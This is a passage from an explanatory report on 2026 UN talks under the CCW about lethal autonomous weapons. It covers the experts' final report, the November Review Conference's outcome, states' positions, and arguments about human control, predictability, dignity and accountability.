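The draft describes the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A person can exercise control before an attack, by choosing the target type and the area, or during it, by approving or stopping each shot. Türkiye insisted in September that the final text did not require constant direct control. Involving a person does not guarantee human judgement, since an operator, like the nurse in a ward trial, may start approving suggestions without checking them. The draft calls for states to reduce this "automation bias", which testers can measure by planting wrong targets among the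 suggestions and counting how many the operator rejects.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after heavy editing on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors and removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, that ethical considerations play a part in their use, and that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought important deletions "at last minute".

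The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript includes a summary of what remained in the report, given to the conference's preparatory committee by the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. The report still requires control and human judgement, and its measures for reducing risk depend on people being able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. His summary is too general to show whether the report kept each limit on place, time and target.

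Replacing "reliable" with "understood" would let a commander decide whether to use a weapon in a town, even knowing that it mistakes one civilian truck in ten for a military one. A rule requiring reliability would keep that weapon out of the town.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the talks' final report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

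### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, was to make the next decision. The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee had proposed negotiating a protocol that would bind the states that joined it, with a draft due by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that a large majority supports.

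The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reports that the states instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

| Who | Position on a binding treaty |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Led the push for a binding CCW protocol |
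| 98 states, by Stop Killer Robots' count | Support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one |
| United States | Preferred voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Held that existing law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections |
| Türkiye | Said in September that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument |

China and the United Kingdom are harder to classify. In September, both welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that others could accept, but neither called for a treaty.

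According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from an organisation that wants a treaty on such weapons, the draft text at about two in the morning on the last night of the talks would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

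The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a task with an end date, but any state that dislikes their text in 2028 can still refuse to make it binding.

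### Existing law with good testing

The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirms that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and nobody at these talks seriously disputes this. Participants disagree about whether that law is enough.

Russia told the preparatory committee it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how. It also expects the weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. The American approach adds detailed domestic testing rules and voluntary international norms. Supporters of this position can point out that the duties to spare civilians and take precautions apply to any technology, so an honest review should reject a weapon that can't be used in line with them. They can also point out that a treaty written in 2028 may describe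 weapons nobody builds in 2038.

Austria objects that national reviews will produce many different interpretations of the same law. Other governments add that the law's drafters never had automated targeting decisions in mind.

This position rests on a factual prediction that good national testing will keep unlawful weapons out of service, so verification evidence could in principle strengthen or weaken it. It would be weaker if a series of approved weapons failed in ways their reviewers should have caught, and stronger if reviewers built up a long record of accurate approvals. States keep most of their reviews secret, so outsiders rarely see this evidence, and governments that hold this position have a good reason to publish more of it.

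### Banning unpredictable weapons and restricting the rest

Since 2021, the ICRC has argued for banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the rest by requiring human supervision and by limiting their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) asked the experts to add the ban on targeting people and a rule confining autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature.

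A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature, whereas a bridge or a house becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, as when soldiers fire from its windows. The ICRC's rule would limit targets to objectives by nature, which would avoid some of the judgements that are hardest for software. It would also make trials more informative, because recognising a type of warship is a more stable task than working out what a house is being used for.

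Evidence could change how the first prohibition applies. If engineers prove that a weapon stays within its limits, and demanding trials show that it recognises its targets within them, the case for calling it unpredictable weakens. The ICRC would still want restrictions, since those results hold only in the tested conditions. People must also decide how predictable a weapon has to be, because no test can set that threshold.

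The argument for the ban on targeting people depends less on evidence. Part of it is practical, because a person can stop being a lawful target in a second by surrendering or being wounded. Weapons that were better at recognizing such changes would weaken that part. The rest is an ethical argument about who should decide to kill, and it applies whatever the error rate.

### Dignity and accountability

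In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. On this view, the person who dies is owed a decision by someone who understands what a life is worth and could choose to spare it. Proving that a machine always follows its ethical code does not answer this ethical objection, which applies even to machines that do.

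Critics reply that war is full of undignified deaths. Someone who fires a shell from twenty kilometres away gives no thought to the person it hits, and a soldier who kills out of hatred shows less respect than a machine with no feelings. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians, the survivors might think dignity a poor reason to forbid it. Evidence of such a reduction could persuade people who weigh dignity against lives, but not those who think such killing is wrong in itself.

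Verification can strengthen or weaken accountability. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee it, or the commander, who did not choose it, and pointless to punish the machine. Under the experts' 2025 draft, responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the weapon but doesn't establish which person should be held responsible.

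Sparrow's argument is weaker for a predictable weapon. If tests show that a drone attacks any large vehicle in its area, a commander who sends it to a road full of buses has in effect chosen to hit buses. Good records can also help assign responsibility by showing whether the commander used the weapon outside its approved domain or it failed within that domain. If it failed within the domain, the people who tested and approved it should explain why.

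But approval can also protect people from blame. Prosecutors usually have to show that someone accused of a war crime acted with intent or knowledge, and a commander with a certificate can truthfully say that everyone believed the weapon was safe. A more impressive proof strengthens this defence. States could respond by making the officials who sign an approval legally responsible for the assumptions behind it, and by compensating victims without waiting for a conviction. Both would require changes in the law.
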